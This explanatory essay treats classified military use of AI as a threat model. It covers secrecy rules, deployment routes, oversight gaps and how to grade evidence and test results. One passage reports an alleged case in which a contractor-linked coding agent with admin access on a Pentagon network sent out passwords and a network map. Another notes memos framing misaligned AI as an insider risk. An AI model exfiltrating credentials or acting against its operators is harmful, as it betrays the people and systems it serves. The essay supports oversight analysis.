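# Classified military use of AI as a threat model: assessing the risks, deciding what to disclose, and informing those who must act

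## What classified military AI is, and who can examine it

Classified military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces and intelligence agencies use on networks or in programmes closed to anyone without government clearance. Some of it is older software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Most of the recent debate is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which write text, code or plans in answer to a typed request (a prompt). Most military versions begin as commercial products. Researchers anywhere can test the public version of such a model, but they cannot test the copy on a closed network, which analysts and officers use to work on intelligence reports, operational plans and sometimes targets.

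The US Department of Defense has the fullest public record of classified military use of AI, so it makes sense to learn the American system of secrecy first. Most people call the department the Pentagon, and it now also calls itself the Department of War.

### Levels, clearances and networks

American officials classify information by the harm a leak could do. They mark it confidential if its release could damage national security, secret if the damage could be serious, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. They also restrict the release of some unclassified information, such as a contractor's prices or a base's maintenance records, which they call controlled unclassified information (CUI).

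A fictional officer, Captain Hale, is writing a fuel plan for an airfield. Her first draft contains pump capacities and a supplier's prices, which make it controlled unclassified information (CUI). The plan becomes secret when she adds the date a bomber squadron will land. An intelligence officer then attaches a top secret page explaining, from an intercepted phone call, why the squadron must land that week. The final addition is a line about fuelling an aircraft that the Air Force does not admit to owning.

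Hale's top secret clearance is not enough to let her read the page about the phone call. She must also have a "need-to-know", meaning that whoever controls the information agrees that her job requires it, and fuel planning probably doesn't. The line about the aircraft belongs to a special access programme, a classified programme that only people on a restricted list may know about. Unless the programme's managers add Hale to the list, she cannot see the line and may never learn that the programme exists. Under the same rules, a tester with a top secret clearance still needs permission for each body of information that an AI system handles.

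In practice, these labels are less clear-cut. Facts that are harmless individually can reveal something classified when combined, as Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. Officials also get labels wrong. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained in a memo of 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. His remedy is an AI-aided tool, due in limited form within 180 days. In an August notice, the Air Force said that hundreds of officials can classify information and acknowledged that overclassification is frequent. Some information about military AI is therefore probably secret by mistake, and outsiders cannot tell which.

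The Pentagon keeps the levels on separate networks. NIPRNet is unclassified and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information and JWICS carries top secret material. IBTimes UK describes both as air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks. Cloud services have a second scale, the Impact Levels (IL). IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers data up to secret. IL7 is less clearly defined. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says it supports "highly restricted data", while Breaking Defense (2026) calls it a semi-official tier. Hale may therefore paste her first draft into a chatbot at IL5, but she needs one at IL6 once the draft includes the squadron's date.

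An Impact Level rates the place where the data sits. It carries no information about how often the model running there is wrong.

### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

A developer such as OpenAI or Google first trains the model and tests it on its own machines, where its staff can see every prompt, output and failure they choose to record. Outsiders can run their own tests on whatever version the company sells to the public, but researchers without a security clearance cannot test the model at any later stage on its way to classified use.

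A cloud provider can then host a copy of the model in a data centre that the government has approved for secret material, or an integrator (a contractor that builds larger systems) can put the model inside its own product. This step can delay a company. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted, citing the *New York Times*, that when OpenAI first agreed to supply classified networks, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Anthropic's Claude had got there earlier through third-party providers. The host's or integrator's cleared staff run the machines and may see logs of what users type, while the developer may see little or nothing.

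Even the Pentagon has not settled how much a supplier may see. On 27 October 2026 Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists the study's questions, which include how vendors obtain network access and accounts, and by what mechanisms they can reach customer data. The board conducting the study has up to twelve months to answer, and by then the models will have been in use for a long time.

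Before Hale can use the software, an official has to grant it an authority to operate, a formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. Reviewers scan the code for weaknesses and check it against security requirements. This used to take some of the Army's vendors six to eight months or longer. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* describes a new platform, connected to the Army's unclassified network, that the service claims can cut an evaluation to minutes. ChatGPT took about as long as the older reviews. Work on a version for CUI began in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), and an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July. It went live on 31 August. Reviewers at this stage see code, test results and paperwork, but no prompts from real users, and their security review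 does not cover whether the model gives good advice about fuel.

Hale finally opens a government variant of the commercial product. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised that data in the unclassified version would stay isolated in the government's environment and would not train the company's public or commercial models. This is a sensible way to protect military data, but it also keeps the company from using one of its ordinary ways of finding faults, which is to study what goes wrong for users and correct it in the next version.

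OpenAI claims to keep more visibility on classified networks. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with the company's own "safety stack" (the filters and monitors around the model) and cleared OpenAI personnel "in the loop". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* adds that the arrangement allows for running and updating classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, to verify that the company's limits hold. All of this is a supplier's account of its own contract. A cleared engineer who sees the model fail on secret material also cannot simply describe the case to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones able to fix it.

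Hale, the user, sees her own prompts and the answers, and she is the person most likely to notice that the model has confused two airfields. Security staff can see more. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, points out that the government monitors user activity on all its classified networks. But agencies designed these monitoring programmes to catch people, and most of the rules behind them define an insider as a person. Auditors, inspectors general and cleared congressional staff can ask for records if they know what to ask for, but academics and journalists have no such route.

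Not every model is introduced through official channels. On 29 October 2026, *WIRED* reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a Pentagon environment on NIPRNet used by several intelligence agencies. According to IBTimes UK's account of the story, the agent ran there for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit, but it did not name the investigators or make clear whether it denied the connection itself. The Pentagon declined to comment on the status of the systems. If the report is right, the public learned of a serious failure on an *unclassified* network through unnamed sources, and the details are still in dispute.

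### The public record so far

Most of the numbers in the record come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use. It opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, approved for controlled unclassified information. According to Joint Base San Antonio's website, Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in an email that the platform was on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil followed at the end of August 2026, accredited at Impact Level 5 according to the Department of War, and Grok arrived at about the same time. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the additions as a push to take AI deeper into everyday military work.

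GenAI.mil's user count has climbed quickly. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put it at one million unique users after two months. By May it was 1.3 million. In June Michael put it at 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026), and later that month the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, said 1.6 million. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported 1.7 million in early July. On 24 September, Graham (2026) reported a weekly figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

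The May and June figures count people who "have used" the platform, including anyone who opened it only once, while the September figure covers a single week and is still larger than all the earlier totals. The arrival of two popular chatbots may explain part of the increase, but no one can calculate a growth rate from these figures until the Pentagon publishes its method.

The count of "agents", programs that carry out several steps on a user's behalf, is even less precise. The Pentagon claimed hundreds of thousands of them in May. Two months later its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, claimed more than 100,000 custom agents. In September an unnamed official complained, "I can't build agents", and added that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). These people probably mean different things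 by the word. The published totals do not separate saved instructions for drafting memos from software that can act across military systems, though the second is a much greater worry.

None of this use is classified. Edwards, citing *Defense One*, wrote that GenAI.mil already hosted models at IL6 and IL7, but in the same article Stanley describes taking the platform to higher classification levels as a future step. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with a separate set of agreements.

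Those agreements grew out of a push in February 2026. At a White House meeting, Michael told technology executives that the military wanted their models at every classification level, without the companies' usual restrictions on use, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters. Claude was then the only leading chatbot on classified networks. Michael later said that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over what Claude could be used for.

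OpenAI soon announced its own classified deal, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as companies that will deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) put the announcement in the context of the dispute with Anthropic. The list includes cloud providers and a chipmaker as well as model developers, so it does not mean eight new chatbots on secret networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract while others were still finalising details.

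By September there was firmer evidence of use. Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others, and that users of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data and targeting software, were now using ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent reported that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces. In October a spokesperson said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The Pentagon has not included the number of classified users, a list of tasks or an error rate in any of these announcements.

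### Secret use and restricted use

A military use of AI is *restricted* when the public knows that it exists but not its details, and *secret* when the government hides its existence. People often call both secret. The eight agreements are restricted, because anyone can read who signed and at which Impact Levels, but hardly anyone can read the contracts or the test results. Special access programmes can be either, since the Pentagon acknowledges some of them and denies or conceals others.

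The public can learn of a secret use by accident. In June 2026, government filings in a lawsuit about a data centre disclosed that a version of Grok had run inside Maven during operations against Iran. The public can now ask how well it performed, but still cannot check the answer. Leaks also reveal secret uses. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports that the National Security Agency uses limited-release models to scan for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems.

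Outsiders can at least reason about a restricted use from its known model, host and purpose, but they have nothing to reason from when the use is secret. A lack of public information is not evidence that a use doesn't exist or that it is going well. The public knows only what press offices, litigants and leakers disclose about military AI, and there is no reason to think this sample is representative.

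### Exemptions from civil AI rules

Several governments now require disclosure or testing of AI under civil law, but the main requirements do not apply to the military, so they do not fill these gaps.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold, deployed or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A company that sells the same chatbot to civilians and to a defence ministry must still comply with the Act for the civilian product, but not for a version it builds for the ministry alone.

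The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to national security activities, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. This is a condition on paper, but the convention leaves each state to judge whether its own secret services meet it.

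The closest thing the United States has to a public register is the AI inventories that federal agencies publish under a 2020 executive order. The order covers only unclassified, non-sensitive uses and exempts AI in defence and national security systems. Later guidance from the White House budget office excuses the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from listing their uses individually.

That exemption also covers a great deal of unclassified use. GenAI.mil holds no classified information and had more than two million users in a single week, yet the inventory rules do not require the Pentagon to list any of this use.

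## Stating the threat model and grading the evidence

The public record of classified military AI is so thin that anyone who calls it dangerous or safe must rely partly on assumptions. Researchers write down their assumptions in a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and which safeguards would have to fail. This turns a vague worry, such as "military chatbots are risky", into a claim that someone with access could check.

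### The parts of a threat model

A threat model needs a system, a user, a harm, the steps that lead to the harm, and the safeguards that should interrupt those steps. Captain Hale's fuel plan can supply all five.

- The system is a government variant of a commercial language model. It runs at IL6 and can search a library of airfield records.
- The user is Hale, a trained planner who consults the model every day and is usually short of time.
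- The harm is that a bomber squadron lands at an airfield that cannot refuel it.
- The steps begin when the model takes pump capacities from another airfield with a similar name. Hale does not compare them with the records, her commander signs the plan, and the logistics staff send too few fuel trucks.
- The safeguards inside the unit are Hale's check and her commander's. Behind them stand outside testing, shared incident records, monitoring by the developer, the press and courts, and whistleblowers.

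Nobody in this scenario means any harm. Other threat models have the same parts but begin with a hostile user, a foreign spy service, or a model that acts against its operators (a form of insider risk).

Listing the steps also shows what someone would have to measure. Suppose the model confuses the airfields in 1 plan out of 100, Hale misses half of those mistakes, and her commander misses 90% of the ones Hale misses. Then 4.5 plans in every 1,000 go out wrong (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0045). The numbers are imaginary, but a mistake plausible enough to fool Hale will probably fool her commander too, so an estimate that assumes both reviewers catch the same share of mistakes would probably be too low.

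If Hale used the same software to tidy her emails, the harm, most of the steps and the tests worth running would be different. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours a moratorium on military AI until better evidence exists, argues that testers can judge these systems only for a specific use in a specific setting. A supplier's claim that its model is "reliable" means little unless the supplier says what the model is reliable at.

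### What classification does to each safeguard

Outside testing probably suffers most. A graduate student could ask the public chatbot a thousand questions about airfields and publish every mistake, but could not ask Hale's IL6 copy any. Companies also withhold information. Discussing Lavender and Gospel, two systems that selected targets in Gaza, the AI Now Institute objected that only the providers knew the details of the evaluations, which leaves sellers to grade their own systems. Developers keep their training data confidential for commercial reasons and armed forces classify what happens afterwards, so an outsider who got past one barrier would still face the other.

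Shared incident records let users learn from one another's mistakes. But Hale's report on the wrong pump capacities would be secret, because it would have to mention the squadron's landing date. A planner in another programme might meet the same fault a month later with no warning. Someone could write a version without the sensitive details, but an official with the authority to approve it would have to find the time.

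A developer's ability to monitor its models depends on the contract and the hosting as well as on classification. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says its arrangement includes its own filters and cleared staff. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI might notice Hale's problem, but Anthropic could not.

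The press can use freedom of information law to request government records, but according to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, the law does not apply to contractors. Courts have more power but use it less often, because they must wait for somebody to sue and judges usually defer to the executive on national security. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows both the deference and its limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In April an appeals panel declined to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, the panel was reluctant to engage in "judicial management" of how the Pentagon secures AI "during an active military conflict". At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess the decision, according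 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a different judge ruled for Anthropic in August, although the company was still fighting a separate designation under another statute. Judges do sometimes overrule the Pentagon, but this plaintiff was a rich company that knew exactly what the government had done to it, and the case was about its treatment as a supplier. A pilot stranded at an airfield with no fuel may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

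That leaves whistleblowers. Someone with a clearance can take a concern to an inspector general or to Congress, but risks prosecution by showing classified documents to a reporter. AI also makes it harder to recognise that there is something to report. Hale might notice a single wrong figure but be unable to tell whether it was a typing error, a bad record or a fault that affects every planner in the command. Automation also leaves fewer potential witnesses. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that as weapons need fewer people to run them, fewer people will know about covert campaigns.

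### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has the most developed argument that secrecy and AI make each other worse. She summarises it in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. National security decisions are already a black box, because the executive classifies them, Congress lacks staff and expertise, and courts defer to the executive. Many AI systems are also black boxes, because users and even programmers cannot see why the system made a recommendation. When national security agencies use these systems, overseers cannot see the decisions and the officials who made them cannot fully explain them.

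The Miller Center excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book describes the consequences. For example, an agency lawyer who must decide whether a strike is legal can ask a human analyst what he considered and why, but she cannot question an algorithm in the same way. If a contractor trained the algorithm, she may also be unable to find out whether the training data included material collected without a required warrant. Deeks expects power to move from lawyers to the engineers who choose what the system gives weight to.

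Secrecy reduces the number of people who can object to a bad plan, and many of those who remain don't understand the technology. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Secrecy and AI can also combine to create what Deeks calls "double unaccountability". If a strike kills civilians, outsiders may not even know whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out, and AI adds uncertainty about whether the fault lies with the developer, the people who trained the system or the operator.

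She claims that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink in officials who are honestly trying to do their jobs.

The "double black box" argument is persuasive about institutions but less well supported on the "double". Its most telling historical examples are good evidence that secrecy lets errors survive, but they involve no AI. In one, the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress gave President Johnson sweeping war powers. In another, the intelligence director's office misunderstood how certain surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court supervising them. It is harder to say whether AI multiplies the problem or simply adds to it, since human judgement is also fairly opaque, and people often give reasons that were not their real ones. Secrecy and AI opacity also differ in that officials can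 declassify a document but can't make a neural network comprehensible by ordering it.

Deeks hopes that technology companies will act as a partial check on the executive. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, accepts Deeks's main thesis but doubts this part, noting that the companies are pushing for military adoption and warning against regulation (*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, 2025). She wrote before Anthropic's refusal, which can be cited in support of either view. Anthropic did try to constrain the Pentagon, but the Pentagon then moved its classified work to competitors.

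### Weapons, wars and open research

In a 2024 paper, Riley Simmons-Edler, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues start from the weapons instead of the institutions. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They still expect wars to become more frequent, because a government that loses fewer of its own soldiers faces less political backlash for going to war. They also expect leaders and the public to find out less about war crimes and weapons that don't work, even when nothing is classified, because fewer people will be on the battlefield to see them.

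The group's second, more technical paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), proposes extra oversight for any system that meets two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to work, and the machine learning must bring AI-specific risks, such as misidentifying targets or degrading in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the system must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy. Hale's fuel planner falls outside this definition, but a chatbot that helps choose targets inside Maven could easily meet it, even if a human approves every strike.

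The risks listed in the paper include undetected failures, decisions that operators cannot understand or audit, arms races, and damage to civilian research. The paper explains the first through "brittleness", the sharp drop in performance when AI meets conditions unlike its training data. Engineers might train a targeting model on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it each time it makes a mistake there. After enough adjustments, the model could do very well in Europe and worse in the tropics, including on terrain that was in the original training data, while the tests showed steady improvement.

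Brittleness is well documented in civilian AI, but the evidence for it in military AI is weaker than the paper's confident tone suggests. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper cites two works for this scenario, a study of how drivers understand an automated car's response to a malicious stop sign and a theoretical article about AI errors. The scenario is a sensible extrapolation, but it would be wrong to cite it as a battlefield failure.

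Both papers also argue that military AI endangers open research. Once governments see civilian AI as a weapons technology, they have a reason to restrict publication, travel and collaboration. The United States has already imposed visa bans on some Chinese researchers and limits on chip exports. The 2024 paper questions whether such measures stop weapons. A drone built for autonomous swarming runs on a small commercial module rated at 100 trillion operations a second, far below the American export threshold of 4,800 trillion that the paper cites. It also gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who later led China's rocket programme.

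If they are right about research, less evidence will be made public. Outsiders learn about military AI largely by testing related civilian systems, and a university laboratory that becomes subject to classification rules stops publishing such tests.

### Which risks would remain without the secrecy

One way to find out whether secrecy makes for a distinct threat model is to ask which risks would go away if the Pentagon declassified and published every record but kept the same model, users and tasks.

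Most of these problems would remain without secrecy. The model would still mix up airfields, Hale would still be short of time, and a targeting system tuned in Europe would still perform worse in the tropics. Deeks's inner box, the opacity of the AI itself, would also remain, because publishing a neural network does not explain why it gave a particular answer.

The larger change is in how long a fault goes uncorrected. Let *f* be the number of failures per use, *u* the uses per day, and *T* the days until someone notices the fault and corrects it. The total number of failures is then *f* × *u* × *T*. With one failure per 1,000 uses and 2,000 uses a day, the model fails twice a day. If an outside researcher finds the fault in ten days, it has caused 20 failures. If a classified programme takes 200 days to find it, it has caused 400, twenty times as many, even though secrecy has not changed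 the model.

Even the lack of outside scrutiny is not unique to the military. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how AI companies use models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions and with permission to run code or launch training runs. Some are "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request. Governments and the public can see little of this, although no classification law is involved. GenAI.mil is also unclassified, and outsiders still have no error rates for it.

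However, classification is a stronger barrier than commercial confidentiality. Describing a faulty model may break a company employee's contract, but for an officer on a classified programme it may be a crime. Staff on a special access programme can also discuss a fault only with people on its access list, whereas a company can tell all of its engineers.

A few risks would largely disappear if the secrecy ended. Units would stop repeating failures that others had already reported. Congress would no longer approve budgets with partial information. Rival governments would have less reason to assume the worst about each other's weapons. According to the 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, that assumption leads policymakers to overestimate military AI and overinvest in it. Some of the pressure on open research would ease, though governments would still want to keep useful civilian advances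 from their rivals.

Most hazards of classified military AI are familiar ones that are harder to correct, though secrecy also produces a smaller group of harms by itself. Classified military AI therefore needs its own entry under "safeguards" but usually not under "harm". Anyone who says a system is dangerous *because* it is secret should be able to name the safeguard that secrecy removed and the step that safeguard would have interrupted.

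### The case for secrecy as a safeguard

Defenders of classified use have a good reply, which is that imaginary declassification would also remove some protections.

Few civilian companies know as much about their users as the government knows about the people on a classified network. A public chatbot serves millions of strangers, some of whom try to make it misbehave, whereas everyone on a classified network has passed a background investigation. Pistillo and colleagues describe common guidelines for granting access to classified information, continuous vetting afterwards, and programmes to intervene when an employee appears to be heading towards a damaging act.

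The network also protects the model. Isolation from the internet makes it harder for an attacker to reach the system or for a misbehaving program to send anything out. Activity logs let investigators reconstruct an incident. The alleged Accenture breach took place on an unclassified network, so it is not a counterexample.

The Pentagon also had a testing system long before chatbots. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) describes its two stages, developmental testing in controlled conditions and then operational testing in realistic ones. Under Pentagon guidance, a reliable system should "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and dependably avoid undesirable behavior. The Pentagon's principles also require that operators be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Supporters of the current rules think that testing, operator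 training and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, cover AI well enough, and civilian chatbots have often been released with fewer safeguards.

Finally, an enemy can use a published weakness. If a report says that a detector misses trucks under a certain pattern of netting, the enemy will use that netting. Some critics of military AI accept a version of this point. In a 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues oppose secrecy in AI research but consider it feasible to protect trained weapons models and their data. In their 2025 paper, they say that governments could agree on validation standards without disclosing sensitive details, and that each could run the tests with its own staff.

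In terms of the product above, defenders argue that *f* is lower on a classified network and that *T* may be short, because a good log can reveal a fault faster than any outside researcher. Both are possible. The argument is strong against spies, vandals and anonymous troublemakers. It is weaker in Hale's case, because her background investigation established that she is loyal but cannot establish whether she will notice the wrong pump capacity. The log will show which figure the model gave her, but a reviewer must know the right figure to spot the problem.

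Test results could settle the matter if outsiders could see them. The 2025 paper criticises Directive 3000.09 for calling for review after a model changes without defining how "substantial" an update must be to require it. Individual programmes may have excellent procedures to fill this gap in the written policy, or none, and the public cannot tell which.

### Grading the evidence

Outsiders have six kinds of evidence. Each kind has one grade for showing that the military uses a system and another for showing how well the system works, since a source that proves use may contain nothing about performance. The grades below are rough judgements.

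| Evidence | That a use exists | How often the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Official documents | Strong | Weak |
| Procurement records | Moderate | None |
| Court filings | Strong | Weak |
| Leaks | Moderate | Weak |
| Experiments on public models | None | Strong for the public model, weak for the military one |
| Tests by cleared evaluators | Strong | Strong for those who can read them in full |

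Official documents are usually right that a programme exists, because a department has little reason to invent one, but they mislead by including only some of the facts. Departments can also start publishing less. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon renamed its AI office, experts urged it to publish the kind of information its predecessor had published. Overclassification keeps other documents from the public.

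The wording of official documents also needs careful reading. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) found that governments and manufacturers were vague about whether loitering munitions (drones that circle an area and then crash into a target) had operated without human oversight. "Human in the loop" can mean a pilot steering by remote control or a tired operator pressing "go". Manufacturers' claims deserve even more suspicion. The AI Now Institute notes that Israeli start-ups advertise AI weapons as "battle-tested", which means that somebody used the product in a war but doesn't establish how well it worked.

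Procurement records show what a military wanted to buy, but not whether the product was delivered or used. In the United States, outsiders often cannot obtain the contracts, and some contracts follow no standard form. The Pentagon's 2025 deals for AI prototypes with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI used "other transaction" agreements, which Pistillo and Stix compare to a blank page for negotiation, so outsiders cannot infer the terms from ordinary procurement rules. Product descriptions are also unreliable, because contractors have an incentive to use whatever language sells. The Miller Center excerpt mentions reports that some Pentagon contractors had used military jargon to make unremarkable technology sound impressive.

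Researchers studying China's military have fewer alternatives, so they rely more on purchase notices and project descriptions. The 2024 paper cites an estimate that 48 Chinese universities and 45 enterprises were working on uncrewed undersea vehicles by 2021. But the city government of Tianjin promotes dozens of these vehicles for both civilian and military use. A record of the navy buying one would be informative, but a university could be buying one for a seabed survey or a minelaying project. An analyst who counts every university purchase as military is likely to overestimate the size of the military programme.

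Court filings are better evidence, because an opponent with access to the facts can challenge them. In April, Newsday reported, Anthropic said in a 96-page filing that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, since the government was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. The claim is still fairly credible, because the government's lawyer did not dispute a similar one in a separate hearing. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model on Pentagon systems without consent, although it said an audit was under way. But filings leave out whatever neither side needs in order to win, and Claude's error rate was irrelevant to this dispute.

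Leaks can reveal what no official would publish, but outsiders often cannot check them. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April* relays a *Politico* story, unrelated to AI, about a classified office for disrupting foreign weapons programmes. *Politico* cited internal records and interviews with officials, and named the office's head. A Pentagon spokesman called the claims "simply not true". Readers might reasonably trust the records over the denial, but they cannot inspect those records. The story also reports that two military commands had objected to the office because of their budgets. Such rivalries give people a reason to leak and probably influence which details they disclose.

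Experiments on public models are the most rigorous evidence outsiders can read. Other researchers can repeat them and dispute the results. But a government variant can differ from the public model that shares its brand name, so the results may not apply to it.

A variant can differ in ways that matter. Pistillo and Stix report that the 2025 agreements provided for custom models, including some that the companies would fine-tune (train further) on the Pentagon's own data. Vincent describes the systems that replaced Claude as "military-tuned". The supplier may have made the model refuse less often or added filters. The model may search different records, use different tools or be six months out of date. Hale's questions also differ from those in a public experiment.

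These differences could make the variant's error rate higher or lower than the public model's. Suppose a public model confuses similar airfields in 5% of tests. Training on military records might reduce that to 1%, or it might teach the model hundreds of abbreviations that look alike and raise it to 10%. The public result is a good reason to test the variant for this fault, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the fault occurs in the variant.

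Disclosure could narrow the gap. White House rules from December 2025 cover the controls that a vendor adds to someone else's language model, such as fine-tuning, filters and system prompts (standing instructions to the model). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* explains that the rules do not apply to national security systems, although they encourage agencies to follow them there where practicable. Where the rules apply, the vendor informs the agency, but the agency need not tell the public.

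Only tests by cleared evaluators provide evidence about the system the military actually uses, under conditions close to those of real use. Some testing of this kind may already take place. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a voluntary testing scheme run by the National Security Agency under a June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. But companies can decline voluntary tests, and a test for cyber risks would not show whether a model mistakes one airfield for another.

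Tests by cleared evaluators can also mislead the people who read the results. The programme decides which version of the model the evaluators see and what data they may use. If they work with harmless unclassified examples, they have not tested the model on the material it will handle. Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can positively guarantee that a model will behave as intended. A clean result means only that these particular tests found no faults. The public then learns only that the system passed, not how many trials it went through or what counted as a pass.

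### How much a clean test proves

Suppose cleared evaluators give Hale's model 300 planning tasks and find no serious failure. Even if those tasks are a random sample of the ones the model would face in use, the true rate of serious failure could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence.

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is high, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which

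(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If planners across a command use the model 2,000 times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 serious failures a day. The trials cannot rule this out with the usual level of confidence, though the true number could be zero.

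The evaluators would need 6,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day, and 60,000 to bring it down to one every ten days. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 300 trials is compatible with about 32 failures a day.

The formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the evaluators wrote 30 questions and reworded each of them ten times, they may have closer to 30 trials than 300. The bound is then about 10%, or 200 failures a day. If every task concerned large, well-documented airfields in peacetime, the result applies only to those. If graders notice only half of the serious failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. And when the supplier replaces the model, the old trials were run on software that Hale no longer uses, so someone has to argue that the new version is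 similar enough for them to count.

Most outsiders have no trial data from the classified system. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in zero trials is (1 − *p*)⁰, which equals 1 for every value of *p*. Any failure rate from 0 to 100% therefore fits the evidence equally well. A critic who says the system must be failing often and a spokesperson who points to the absence of reported failures are both estimating a rate that the public evidence does not measure.

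Outsiders can still honestly make conditional claims, such as "If the variant behaves like the public model, it will confuse similar airfields in about 5% of cases." A cleared tester would then know exactly what to check. Outsiders can also ask how many trials the evaluators ran, which tasks they chose, who marked the answers, and whether the model has changed since. A vague reply would be a reason to give less weight to the claim that the system passed, though it would not prove that the system is unsafe.

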